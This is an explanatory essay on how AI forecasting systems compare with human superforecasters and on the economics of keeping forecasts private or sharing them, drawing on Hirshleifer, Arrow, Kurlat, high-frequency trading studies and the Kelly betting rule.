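# Will Superior AI Forecasting Be Kept Private or Shared?

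## How good are AI forecasters, and who has the best ones?

AI forecasting is the use of AI models to estimate the likelihood of future events, such as who will win an election, whether two countries will go to war, or what a company will earn next year. It grew out of research on human forecasters. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly credentialed analysts of the cold war disagreed about fundamentals, which made their expertise hard to judge. He began scoring people's predictions. In tournaments he later helped to run, a small group repeatedly finished near the top and became known as superforecasters. Researchers have since tried to get the same accuracy from large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, and in 2026 they matched it or came very close.

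The speed of AI's progress in forecasting surprised many people who follow the subject. The statistician Nate Silver had expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match superforecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* mentioned their disagreement in October 2025, when superforecasters still had a clear lead.

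### Probabilities, scores and prices

A forecast is a stated probability, or range of probabilities, for a future event. It is hard to judge a forecast from a single outcome, because a 70% forecast may have been right even if the event didn't happen. So researchers score many forecasts together, and most use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better.

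Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a treaty will be ratified, and it is, and a 20% chance that rail workers will strike, and they don't. The squared errors are (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, and the Brier score is their average, 0.065. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

The score also rewards honesty. If an event really has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who exaggerates to 90% can expect 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as someone who answers 50%. Nobody can expect to do better than 0.21 on that question. Every Brier score reflects both the forecaster's skill and how unpredictable the events are, and nobody can cleanly separate the two. This is why scores can only be compared when forecasters answer the same questions, and why people disagree about how much better forecasters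 can get.

A prediction market is an exchange for contracts that pay a fixed sum, say $1, if an event happens. A contract trading at 62 cents implies a probability of about 62%, ignoring fees and the like. Prices move as traders learn things. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) shows how fast this can happen with an example from June 2025, when Elon Musk announced that the AI model Grok 4 would come out just after July 4 and the market's odds of a release that year jumped to between 95% and 99%. Crowd forecasts of this sort are generally pretty good. A study of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms found that the stated probabilities generally matched how often things happened, with systematic bias in some of the most consequential areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). It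 is therefore hard for an AI system to beat a heavily traded market.

### What an owner can keep back

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to stop people from using it, as with street lighting. A forecast on an open website qualifies, since a million people can read the same probability, but a forecast on a private server does not, because the owner can shut everyone out.

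The owner of an AI forecaster can keep three things private: its forecasts, the system that produces them, and the evidence of their accuracy. The system includes the AI model and the search, prompting and correction steps that turn a question into a probability. Without evidence of accuracy, outsiders have little reason to believe the forecasts. Owners can share some of these things and withhold others. For example, a company can post forecasts every day without explaining its method. In 2025, researchers at the hedge fund Bridgewater published their system's method and test scores, but this did not give outsiders the system itself or its daily forecasts.

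The main things an owner can do with a good forecast are trade on it, sell it, use it in their own decisions, and publish it. One firm can do several of these at once.

### How AI systems compare with the best people

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, and scores the answers as the outcomes become known. Half of the questions are generated from databases such as economic time series and conflict records, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a perfect score is 100, an uninformed guess scores 50, and scores are adjusted for the difficulty of the questions.

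The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that the best AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters on that benchmark. The top AI entry came from the startup Cassi AI, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were also too close to the superforecasters to tell apart. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, meaning that if its system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions. The institute gives that result extra weight because database questions favour software that can look up many figures quickly, while market questions tend to concern one-off events that call for judgment.

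The human side of this comparison is a problem because the institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, so they and the current AI systems never faced the same questions. The institute adjusts statistically for question difficulty, but warns that the adjustment grows less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. However, a reader of its October 2025 update pointed out that a group's median is usually more accurate than any given member, so an AI that ties with the median has probably overtaken most individual superforecasters.

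Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that AI has not reached parity with human superforecasters. The firm sells human superforecasts, so it has a stake in the question, but one of its complaints is substantive. An AI that anchors on market prices will move whenever the market does, including when the market overreacts to news. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examines this using ForecastBench, which gives entrants the market price on market questions. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August 11, 442 did worse than the price they had been given, and none beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. An entrant that copied the price would therefore have ranked near the top on market questions, so we can't learn much from those questions about which of the leaders, human or AI, have independent insight.

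Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a cleaner comparison by having paid professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same live questions over the same months. It then compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. The head-to-head score on a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two sides gave to what actually happened. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots trailed by 20 points, which means the professionals typically put about 22% more probability on the true outcome. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* puts the gap at 1.25 points in spring 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, puts it at 0.26 for the summer, or about a quarter of one percent, with a p-value of 0.935, so the sample gives no reason to think either team was better.

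Humans did better in the individual rankings. Four professionals finished above every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. The bots also vary widely in skill. A handful match the professionals, but a team of all 274 trailed them by 12 points.

The Metaculus Cup is an open contest of about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and a bot from the startup Preseen came third. Metaculus users gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer cup, but two AI systems, one of them built by the startup Mantic, finished ahead of all 600-odd human entrants. Luck can matter a lot over fifty questions, and de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compares such results to exhibition matches. He is a forecaster who works with Preseen, but a year earlier he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the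 best people on social and political questions. He now says they are close.

All of this concerns fairly short-range questions with clear answers. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) draws on conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute to list what remains unproven. One gap is conditional questions, such as how a change of government would affect the odds of a market crash. When the institute tested AI systems on these about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, and experts there still thought them behind top superforecasters. Causal questions are even harder. A bad economy may cause a change of government and then persist, so a forecast that the two go together doesn't show whether one causes the other. Both human and AI forecasters also keep underestimating AI progress. In the summer they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the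 Millennium Prize problems in mathematics during 2026, and AI then solved one.

### Inside one system

Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster is the best-documented system from a trading firm, and most of its parts have counterparts elsewhere. It works in four steps.

1. Ten copies of an AI agent receive the question and research it independently. Each decides what to search for, reads the results, and searches again in light of them, then gives a probability with its reasoning.
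2. A supervisor agent reads all ten lines of reasoning and looks for disagreements, for example over how often events of this kind usually happen.
3. The supervisor runs further searches to settle those disagreements. If it has high confidence in a revised forecast, the system uses that; otherwise it keeps the plain average of the ten.
4. A statistical correction pushes the result away from 50%.

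The last step corrects for language models' tendency to make forecasts too close to 50%. Where the evidence supports 85%, a model's forecast will often be 60%. The correction, known as Platt scaling, multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a constant, here √3 (about 1.73). It raises a forecast of 70% (odds of 2.33 to 1) to 81% (odds of about 4.3 to 1) and leaves a forecast of 50% unchanged. It makes a forecast worse if the original is on the wrong side of 50%, so it only helps a system that is already fairly accurate.

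Alur and colleagues measured how much each part of their system contributes on 498 ForecastBench questions. A single run scored 0.1182, the average of ten runs 0.1140, the version with the supervisor 0.1125, and the full system 0.1076. In an earlier attempt, a model read the ten forecasts and picked a final number without doing new searches. This did worse than plain averaging, apparently because the model gave too much weight to outliers.

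| Questions | AIA Forecaster | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, 498 questions | 0.108 | Superforecasters 0.111 |
| ForecastBench, market questions only | 0.075 | Superforecasters 0.074; market price 0.097 |
| 1,610 questions from liquid markets | 0.126 | Market price 0.111 |
| 64 live markets, August 2025 | 0.100 | Market price 0.111 |

The third row matters most to a trading firm. The researchers took 322 markets on politics, economics and technology, all with substantial trading, and had the system forecast each one at five dates. Its forecasts were clearly worse than the market price. But a blend that gave about a third of the weight to the AI and two thirds to the price scored 0.106, better than either alone and about 4% better than the price. A weaker forecaster can improve a stronger one if the two make different mistakes, and the AI evidently had some information or judgment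 that the price didn't reflect. I would treat the size of the gain as rough, because the questions all resolved within seven weeks in spring 2025 and five forecasts on the same market are far from five independent tests.

In tests on past events, a search engine may return an article that gives away the answer, even when researchers have told it to exclude anything published after a certain date. Alur and colleagues checked 502 search results by hand and estimated that about 1.65% of all results leaked information. As a worst case, they replaced every suspicious forecast with 50%, which changed the score only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. The test on 64 live markets avoids this problem. The system did slightly better than the market price there, but with so few questions the difference can't be distinguished from luck. Without search, the system scored 0.361, much worse than answering 50% to every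 question.

### Who is ahead

Three kinds of organisation hold strong forecasting systems: startups that specialise in forecasting, trading firms, and the big AI developers.

The startups mostly don't build their own frontier models. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports that the approach that had worked best in tournaments was an off-the-shelf model plus research steps designed for forecasting. Mantic, Preseen, FutureSearch and Cassi all compete on what they add to the underlying models. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, by the blogger Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, cites a Metaculus estimate that good additions are worth about nine months of progress in those models. The estimate comes from autumn 2025, when the five best bots beat plain versions of the same model by 5 to 11 points per question. Plain models were gaining about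 0.9 points a month, so the bots' lead was roughly six to twelve months. Several people in the field told Alexander that nine months was too low, but by November he put general models like ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind the specialists, and expected them to match top humans by the end of the year.

Whichever figure is right, the lead is short, and specialists will keep it only if they continue to improve. Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) describes Mantic's latest work, in which it trained a small model, Inkling 2 Small, directly on forecasting. Mantic had the model research questions and rewarded it based on the probability it had given to the actual outcome.

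Good training questions were scarce. About 848,000 numerical questions resolved on Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi in 2026, but only about 3,900 were left after Mantic removed duplicates, sports, weather, crypto prices and trivia, so it generated 45,000 more from news stories. Mantic also needed research tools that return only what was available on a given past date, so it built its own databases, including a searchable copy of Wikipedia's whole revision history. If it had called outside services for the data, the training run would have taken around nine years.

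The rewards are noisy as well. In a simulation with 250 outcomes, an overconfident forecast beat a perfectly calibrated one 60% of the time, although the calibrated forecast scored much better on average. Mantic therefore scored the model partly on the outcome and partly against a reference forecast from several frontier models working together.

The resulting agent was roughly as accurate as Anthropic's Fable 5.2 at its medium setting, at a fifteenth of the cost per forecast, on 200 numerical questions that the model could not have seen. The lower cost makes it practical to produce far more forecasts than a team of people would attempt. Mantic produced 100,000 forecasts of revenue and earnings for the companies in the S&P 500, covering 50 scenarios, both if each scenario happens and if it doesn't.

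Even the more expensive AI forecasting systems cost much less than human forecasters. Alexander asked FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The answer was 7%, with 212 sources, and it took five minutes and cost $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on the interpretation of the question. Hiring a team of superforecasters to answer the same question can cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks.

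Members of the public can already get forecasts nearly as good as the best known ones. FutureSearch sells forecasts by the question, and Preseen posts many of its own online. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows forecasts and reasoning from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside forecasts from experts and the Metaculus community. General chatbots are a few months behind the best AI forecasters. Some methods are also public. The bot that won the Metaculus tournament in the second quarter of 2025 was open-source, as Metaculus noted at the time.

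The best AI forecasters may not be publicly known. Leaderboards rank only the systems that owners choose to enter, and an owner who trades on a forecasting system has little reason to enter it. Bridgewater published results from 2025 and may well have something better now. Alexander mentions, as a hint rather than evidence, that the trading firm Jane Street is building its own data centre. ForecastBench lets teams enter anonymously, and in July one such entry ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. The startup Torchcast held the top three places on the preliminary table and gave the organisers only an outline of its method.

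The AI developers are even harder to rank. Outsiders can test their released models, and xAI and Google DeepMind have entered their own systems, but reports of how developers use unreleased models are mostly rumour. One reviewer of a later Alexander post, a person with what he calls minimal inside information, suggested that AI companies already take strategic advice from their unreleased models.

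### How far past human level

Alexander quotes the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who predict that "AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think that much of what decides such events is chance, so some error is irreducible, as in the 70% question whose best possible Brier score is 0.21. They also think that skilled people are already near the limit, especially teams using simple automated tools, which are harder to beat than a lone superforecaster.

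Daniel Reeves has offered evidence for a plateau in forecasting accuracy. A 2010 study he co-wrote found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on American football games and 6% on film box-office takings. If traders with money at stake could improve so little on a crude formula, there may not have been much room for improvement.

Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sport is a misleading test, since leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep games close. In the sports data, the market's Brier score was 0.04 better than guessing 50%. On Metaculus, where most questions concern world affairs, the professionals' score is 0.13 better, about three times the improvement the sports data would suggest is possible. The limit on accuracy in sport therefore doesn't carry over to world affairs, though these figures don't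 show what the limit there is.

Alexander uses three rough comparisons to estimate how good AI forecasters could get, on a scale where professionals score about 35 and a perfect forecaster about 100. If the best AI improves on the best people by as much as markets improved on simple models in Reeves's study, it would peak at 56. If it improves on them by as much as Samotsvety, a celebrated forecasting team, beats ordinary superforecasters, it would peak at 65. If forecasting resembles chess, where programs kept improving long after they beat the world champion, it would peak at 85. Alexander calls some of this napkin maths and admits that it relies on AI-generated inputs. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond top humans.

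The trend partly supports his view. The bot team narrowed its gap with the professionals by almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. It then gained only about one point by the summer, when it would have gained three or four at the plain models' rate of 0.9 points a month. The slowdown could be the start of a plateau, but it could equally be noise, since the uncertainty on the spring result alone ranged from nearly 5 points behind the professionals to more than 2 ahead. De Neufville thinks the systems have obvious room to improve, because some of their failures are mundane, such as being unable to read certain web pages. The standard set by the professionals is also changing, since top human forecasters now use AI in their own research.

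Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction has held so far, since no comparison shows an AI system clearly ahead of the best human teams. The strongest sign that forecasts can still improve is the Bridgewater result on liquid markets, where combining the market price with a mediocre AI forecast was more accurate than using the price alone. This would have been impossible if prices were already as accurate as forecasts can be.

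How much room for improvement counts as meaningful depends on who is using the forecast. Alexander calculates that if a market stands at 50% on an event that will in fact happen, the ideal AI would forecast 54%, 56% or 62% on average, depending on which of his three ceilings is used. A voter or a minister might not notice a four-point difference, but a trader who can buy at 50 cents could profit from it and so has a reason to keep the forecast private.

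## Why can a forecast be worth more when nobody else has it?

A trader who buys at 50 cents because a better forecast puts the event at 54% is buying from someone who lacks that forecast. If everyone had it, the price would already be about 54 cents and the trader would have nothing to gain. Part of a forecast's value to its owner therefore comes from other people not having it. Economists distinguish between the private value of information, its worth to the person who holds it, and its social value, its worth to everyone together. Jack Hirshleifer's classic 1971 paper, *The Private and Social Value of Information*, describes a community in which a perfect forecast makes one person much better off but adds nothing to what the community has.

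### One person knows the harvest

Everyone in the example is identical, and the only good is corn. Each person has 100 units now. Next year each will have 200 units if the harvest is good (Hirshleifer's state a) or 80 if it is bad (state b), and everyone believes the chance of a good harvest is 60%. Nobody can store corn, but people can trade claims. A claim delivers one unit of corn next year if a particular state occurs and nothing otherwise, like a prediction market contract that pays in corn.

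A claim on the good harvest costs 0.3 units of today's corn, and a claim on the bad harvest costs 0.5. The bad-harvest claim costs more, although the bad harvest is less likely, because an extra unit of corn matters more when corn is scarce. At these prices nobody wants to trade. Each person's wealth, measured in today's corn, is 100 + 0.3 × 200 + 0.5 × 80 = 200.

Hirshleifer measures how well off people are by adding the logarithm of this year's corn to the expected logarithm of next year's. With logarithms, extra corn counts for less when someone already has plenty. Without a forecast, this sum is ln 100 + 0.6 ln 200 + 0.4 ln 80 = 9.537.

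Now suppose one person secretly learns that the harvest will be good. Her 80 bad-harvest claims are worthless, but nobody else knows this, so she sells them for 40 units and uses the proceeds to buy 133.3 good-harvest claims. Next year she has 333.3 units instead of 200. If she had learned the harvest would be bad, she would have sold her 200 good-harvest claims for 60 units, bought 120 bad-harvest claims, and had 200 units instead of 80. Before she knows which news she will get, her expected utility is 10.210.

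She can do better still by speculating. If the harvest will be good, she spends her whole wealth of 200, including the corn she meant to eat this year, on 666.7 good-harvest claims. She then publishes the forecast, and the price rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Her claims are now worth 333.3, and she sells half to buy corn for this year. If the harvest will be bad, she does the same with bad-harvest claims, and her wealth rises to 500 because their price goes from 0.5 to 1.25. Her expected utility is 10.883, and she gains from publishing the forecast once she has bought.

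If an outsider instead announces the coming harvest to everyone before they trade, the claims that will pay out rise in price and the others become worthless. Everyone wants to sell the worthless claims and nobody will buy them, so each person eats what they would have eaten anyway. Hirshleifer concludes that the community should pay the outsider nothing for the announcement.

| Who knows the coming harvest | Corn this year | Next year, good harvest | Next year, bad harvest | Expected utility |
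|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 200 | 80 | 9.537 |
| Everyone | 100 | 200 | 80 | 9.537 |
| One person, who rearranges her claims | 100 | 333.3 | 200 | 10.210 |
| One person, who speculates | 166.7 or 250 | 333.3 | 200 | 10.883 |

To her, the rise in utility from 9.537 to 10.210 is worth as much as 40% more corn in both years, and the rise to 10.883 is worth as much as 96% more. The forecast doesn't increase the total amount of corn. If she has a thousand neighbours, her extra 133.3 units after a good harvest leave each of them with about 0.13 units less, which they would hardly notice. Hirshleifer compares the effort spent on such forecasts to mining gold for use as money. The mining uses up labour, but prices adjust, so the larger stock of money is no more useful than the smaller one.

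His forecaster is certain, which no AI system is, but the same arithmetic applies to weaker forecasts. A forecaster who can only move the 60% to 90% or 10% gets a gain of 0.348, about half the gain from certainty. One who can only move it to 64% or 56% gets 0.003, which is equivalent to less than 0.2% more corn. A gain that small is useful only if the forecaster can repeat it over many events.

### When people can change what they plant

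Information has social value only if it changes what people do, and in the example so far people can only trade. Hirshleifer therefore adds production. Each person can give up one unit of corn now to grow 2.5 extra units next year, but must choose between a crop that grows only if the harvest is good and one that grows only if it is bad. At market prices, the good-harvest crop is worth 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75, less than the unit given up to plant it, and the bad-harvest crop is worth 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. Everyone plants the bad-harvest crop, and will have 200 units if the harvest is good or 82.5 if it is bad.

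If everyone learns that the harvest will be good, the price of a good-harvest claim rises to 0.5, everyone switches crops, and each person has 202.5 units instead of 200. The extra corn would not exist without the public forecast, so the forecast has social value. If the news is bad, everyone has already planted the right crop and nothing changes.

A secret forecast doesn't improve planting, even by the person who holds it. She knows the bad-harvest crop will yield nothing, but others will still pay 0.5 for each claim on it. So she plants it anyway, sells those claims along with the rest of her bad-harvest claims, and uses the money to buy good-harvest claims. She ends up with 337.5 units.

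Averaged over the two kinds of news, the secret forecast brings its holder 130.5 extra units of corn, while the public one brings each person 1.5, so an individual would pay up to 87 times as much corn for the secret. But the public forecast benefits everyone, so in a community of more than 87 people it creates more corn in total than the holder of the secret can take from the others. In a country of millions, the public forecast would be worth far more than the secret one, but no single person would have much reason to pay for it.

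The example also shows that a small improvement in accuracy can be profitable to trade on even if it has no social value. People would keep planting for a bad harvest until the public probability of a good one passed about two thirds, and would switch to the good-harvest crop only above about 80%. A public forecast that moves the probability from 60% to 64% changes nobody's planting, but a trader who has it first can profit. In a real economy people have different thresholds, so a small change will affect some decisions, but probably far fewer than one would expect from the trading profits.

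### Foreknowledge and discovery

Hirshleifer distinguishes foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge is early knowledge of something everyone will learn in time, such as how the coming harvest will turn out. Discovery is finding out something that would otherwise stay hidden, such as the properties of a material or the millionth digit of pi. His example is an alloy with a melting point high enough to make fusion power cheap. If such an alloy is possible, nobody will know unless someone looks for it.

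Most forecasts in tournaments and prediction markets are foreknowledge. Everyone will eventually know who won an election, so someone who predicts the winner correctly only knows it sooner. Knowing sooner has social value if people use the time to prepare, and private value if the holder trades with people who don't yet know. Forecasts of what would happen under different policies are closer to discovery, because people only observe the result of the policy that a government actually chooses. AI systems have been weakest on these conditional and causal questions.

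Both kinds of information can pay through trading. Hirshleifer illustrates this with Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794 and then spent years on largely fruitless lawsuits against people who copied it. Whitney knew before anyone else that the machine would change the price of cotton, the value of land that could grow it, and the prospects of firms that stored and shipped it. He could have traded on that knowledge but apparently didn't. Today a company with a good forecaster can likewise trade on its forecasts without a patent.

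Disagreement adds to the spending. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to run and shows which horse is fastest, information worth $5 to society. An owner who is sure his horse will win and expects to make $90 by betting on it won't pay for the race alone. Several owners who are each equally sure of their own horses will split the cost, although most of them must be wrong. Trading firms that each believe they have the best AI forecaster are in a similar position, and together they can spend more on forecasting than their forecasts are worth to society.

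### Too much forecasting, or too little?

The older view among economists was that markets produce too little information. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Kenneth Arrow, 1962) gave the standard argument. Firms invest too little in research because it is risky and they can rarely capture its full value. A buyer can reproduce information at little or no cost, and even using it tends to reveal it. A seller also has trouble showing buyers what they would be paying for without giving it away. In Arrow's account, information should be free to all, since passing it on costs almost nothing, but a private firm profits from its information only to the extent that others can't use it.

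Hirshleifer accepts that producers of information capture only part of its benefit to society, but points out that they can also profit from the price changes it will cause. The size of that profit has no fixed relation to the benefit. In his example, a small improvement in locomotives might send a new railway along a different route and completely change land values along both the old and new routes. Someone who knew about the improvement in advance could make a fortune, even if it barely improved transport.

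In a 1967 working paper, *Notes on the Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer argued that private firms tend to spend too much on generating information and too little on spreading it, and joked that the government should support "industrial research less but industrial espionage more". His 1971 paper is more careful. It concludes that all spending on forecasts is waste when people can only trade, but that when they can also change what they produce, the benefits of those changes may or may not justify the cost.

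Arrow and Hirshleifer disagree less than it seems, because they were considering different ways of earning money from information. Arrow's argument fits forecasts that help many people but don't move a large market, such as an early warning of an outbreak in a poor region. These forecasts earn little, so companies will make too few of them. Hirshleifer's argument fits forecasts of company earnings or interest rates, where large markets let the first person to know profit at other traders' expense.

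AI changes the balance between two kinds of waste, overspending on forecasting and withholding forecasts from people who could use them. FutureSearch can answer a question for $8, so producing one more forecast uses few resources. Overspending is most likely in the expensive work of building a better system than rivals have. Once a forecast exists, sharing it costs almost nothing, so withholding it saves almost nothing and loses any useful decisions people would have made with it.

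### What the measurements show

Kurlat (2019), in *The Social Value of Financial Expertise*, measured the gap between the private and social value of expertise in the market for junk bonds, which are bonds from companies with a relatively high risk of default. Banks that sell these bonds to investors have to forecast which companies will fail to repay. Kurlat estimated that at the margin the social value of this expertise is 0.16 of its private value. Of the last dollar that a bank earns by being better at telling good bonds from bad, 16 cents is a gain to society and 84 cents comes from other people. Since a bank will spend up to a dollar to earn that dollar, most of the last dollar it spends is a waste for society.

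The estimate rests on a model in which sellers know whether their assets are good and buyers can only partly tell. Because buyers end up with some bad assets, they pay less for every asset, and some owners of good assets refuse to sell at that price. A bank with more expertise gains privately by avoiding more of the bad assets. It also buys more good ones, and society gains because this raises the price slightly and persuades a few reluctant owners to sell.

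Kurlat showed that three measurable quantities are enough to calculate the ratio:

r = η × (1 − (1 − f) / α)

Here f is the share of traded assets that turn out bad, α is the average amount banks get back per dollar invested, and η is the percentage by which sales of good assets rise when banks have 1% more money to invest. If banks make high profits even though many of the assets they buy turn out bad, they must be paying very little for the good ones. Many owners of good assets are then probably choosing not to sell, and each one who does sell creates a large gain.

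In an earlier version under the same title, Kurlat (2016) calculated this ratio for 585 junk bonds issued between 1987 and 1990. About 9% defaulted, banks earned roughly 4.6 cents per dollar from fees and first-day price rises, and η was 1.13. The ratio was therefore 1.13 × (1 − 0.91 / 1.046), or about 0.15, and other time windows gave ratios between 0.09 and 0.26. For venture capital, where investors decide which young companies to fund, the ratio was between 0.64 and 0.83. Kurlat (2017), an intermediate draft, had 0.18 for junk bonds and 0.73 for venture capital.

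Venture capital comes out much higher because good judgment there brings in more companies that would gain a lot from selling a stake. Companies that issue junk bonds can often borrow elsewhere, so better judgment changes less of what they do. Similarly, in the corn example, a forecast has social value only to the extent that it changes planting.

The exact figures are less certain than the ranking. To estimate η for junk bonds, Kurlat used the 1990 collapse of Drexel Burnham Lambert, a bank with more than 40% of the market, but a recession began at about the same time and may have affected the estimate. The ratio also applies only to the last dollar spent, so we can't use it to work out how much financial expertise is too much.

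High-speed trading comes closer to Hirshleifer's case of pure exchange. Futures on the S&P 500 index trade in Chicago, and funds that track the same index trade on other exchanges. When the price in Chicago moves, offers to trade the funds stay at the old price for a few thousandths of a second, and the first trader to reach them can buy or sell at that price. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blamed the resulting contest on exchanges processing orders one at a time in the order they arrive, so that someone is always first even when everyone sees the news at the same time.

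A private company spent $300 million on a cable that cut the transmission time between Chicago and New York from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and trading firms reportedly paid as much as $300,000 a month to use it, according to Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*. Microwave links soon overtook it. The typical trading opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 but only 7 in 2011, so competition raised the speed a firm needed to capture one, but the profit from each stayed about the same.

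*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses nine weeks of message records from the London Stock Exchange to measure what traders gain by acting first. The records include failed orders, which ordinary market data leave out, so they show who lost each race as well as who won. There was about one race per minute in the shares of each of Britain's hundred largest listed companies. The most common gap between the winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and the average race was worth about £2. Six firms won 82% of the races, and races made up about 22% of trading volume. Extrapolating to stock markets worldwide gives a total of roughly $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

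Nobody has a full account of what trading firms spend to compete on speed. Budish, Lee and Shim estimated in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2024) that the three main American exchange groups earned between $675 million and $790 million in 2015 from selling fast data and space near their servers, and between $1.3 billion and $1.5 billion in 2022. Trading firms also pay for cables, specialised hardware and engineers. In the 2015 model, competition pushes spending up until it uses up the traders' gains, and ordinary investors bear the cost through slightly worse prices. In practice, six firms take most of the wins, so some of the money probably remains as profit.

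Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges process orders in batches, for example every tenth of a second, so that tiny differences in speed would stop mattering. The large exchanges haven't adopted this because, according to the 2024 paper, they earn several times more from selling speed than from trading fees.

The speed race is a poor guide to longer-range forecasting, because nobody can build a hospital or cancel an investment in the microseconds before a price adjusts. A forecast that arrives six months early leaves time to act, so its possible social value is much larger. AI systems that compete to trade first on a news story are closer to the speed race.

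### Policy, health and war

Hirshleifer assumes that people can buy a claim on every possible outcome, but both he and Arrow acknowledged that real economies don't have such markets. Markets are most lacking for the events that matter most to the public, and most trading on prediction markets concerns sport. The forum post *how ai will save prediction markets* argues that opening a market on whether a clinical trial will succeed won't be enough to attract informed traders, because they need less informed people to trade against. Otherwise, anyone who receives an offer should suspect that the other side knows more. A secret forecast about a clinical trial may therefore earn little on a prediction market, although its owner can still trade the drug company's shares.

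A forecast's trading value depends on whether the event moves a large market, which has little to do with how many people need to know. Knowing a central bank's rate decision a day early could be worth a fortune to a trader, but telling the public a day early would help almost nobody prepare. Early warning of a famine in a small country could save thousands of lives without moving any major price. A forecast of a war near an oil-exporting region would be valuable to both traders and the people in the war's path, so traders would have strong reasons to keep it secret, while those people would have the most to gain from its publication.

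He also assumes that the forecast can't change the event. Farmers can't change the weather, but health officials can vaccinate people before an outbreak and diplomats can negotiate before a war. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, gives the example of the biblical prophet Jonah, who predicted the destruction of Nineveh. The inhabitants repented and the city survived. A forecast like this can be worth far more than one that only redirects investment, because it can prevent the loss altogether. But it worsens the forecaster's Brier score, since a 90% forecast of a disaster that people then avert is scored as a large error.

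Everyone in the example has the same endowment, so nobody has a particular risk to insure against. In reality, people who live on flood plains face risks that others don't, and an early announcement can come before they have had a chance to buy insurance. People also differ in what they can pay. A family that could flee a war zone with a month's warning may value the forecast more than any hedge fund does but be unable to bid for it.

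Finally, the example assumes that one person's trades are too small to move the price, so the forecaster can sell all her worthless claims at 0.5. A firm trying to make millions from a forecast about a treaty or an epidemic would often be trading in a thin market, where each purchase pushes the price closer to the firm's forecast and makes the next purchase less profitable.

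## How much can a trader earn from a better forecast before the advantage fades?

A trader's profit from a better forecast depends on the gap between her probability and the market price, which traders call her edge, and on how much money she can invest before her own orders close that gap, which traders call the edge's capacity.

### How much to bet

Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and pays $1 if an event happens, and the event's true chance is 60%. The trader's edge is ten points, and each contract pays 60 cents on average. Betting all her money every time gives her the highest average profit, but a single loss leaves her with nothing, and her chance of surviving ten such bets is 0.6%.

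The Kelly rule, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956, gives the stake that makes a bankroll grow fastest over a long series of bets. If she stakes a fraction f, a win multiplies her money by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Because the results multiply, long-run growth depends on the average logarithm:

0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

A trader with a 60% chance of winning an even-money bet maximizes her long-run growth by staking 20% of her bankroll, the fraction f at which 0.6 / (1 + f) = 0.4 / (1 − f). Her bankroll will then grow by about 2% per bet and double about every 34 bets. For any price q and probability p, she should stake a fraction (p − q) / (1 − q) of her bankroll.

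The growth rate of a trader's money is roughly proportional to the square of the trader's edge. If an event's true chance is 54% and the trader can bet on it at even odds, the stake that maximizes growth is 8% of the trader's money. At that stake, the money grows by about 0.3% per bet and takes more than 200 bets to double.

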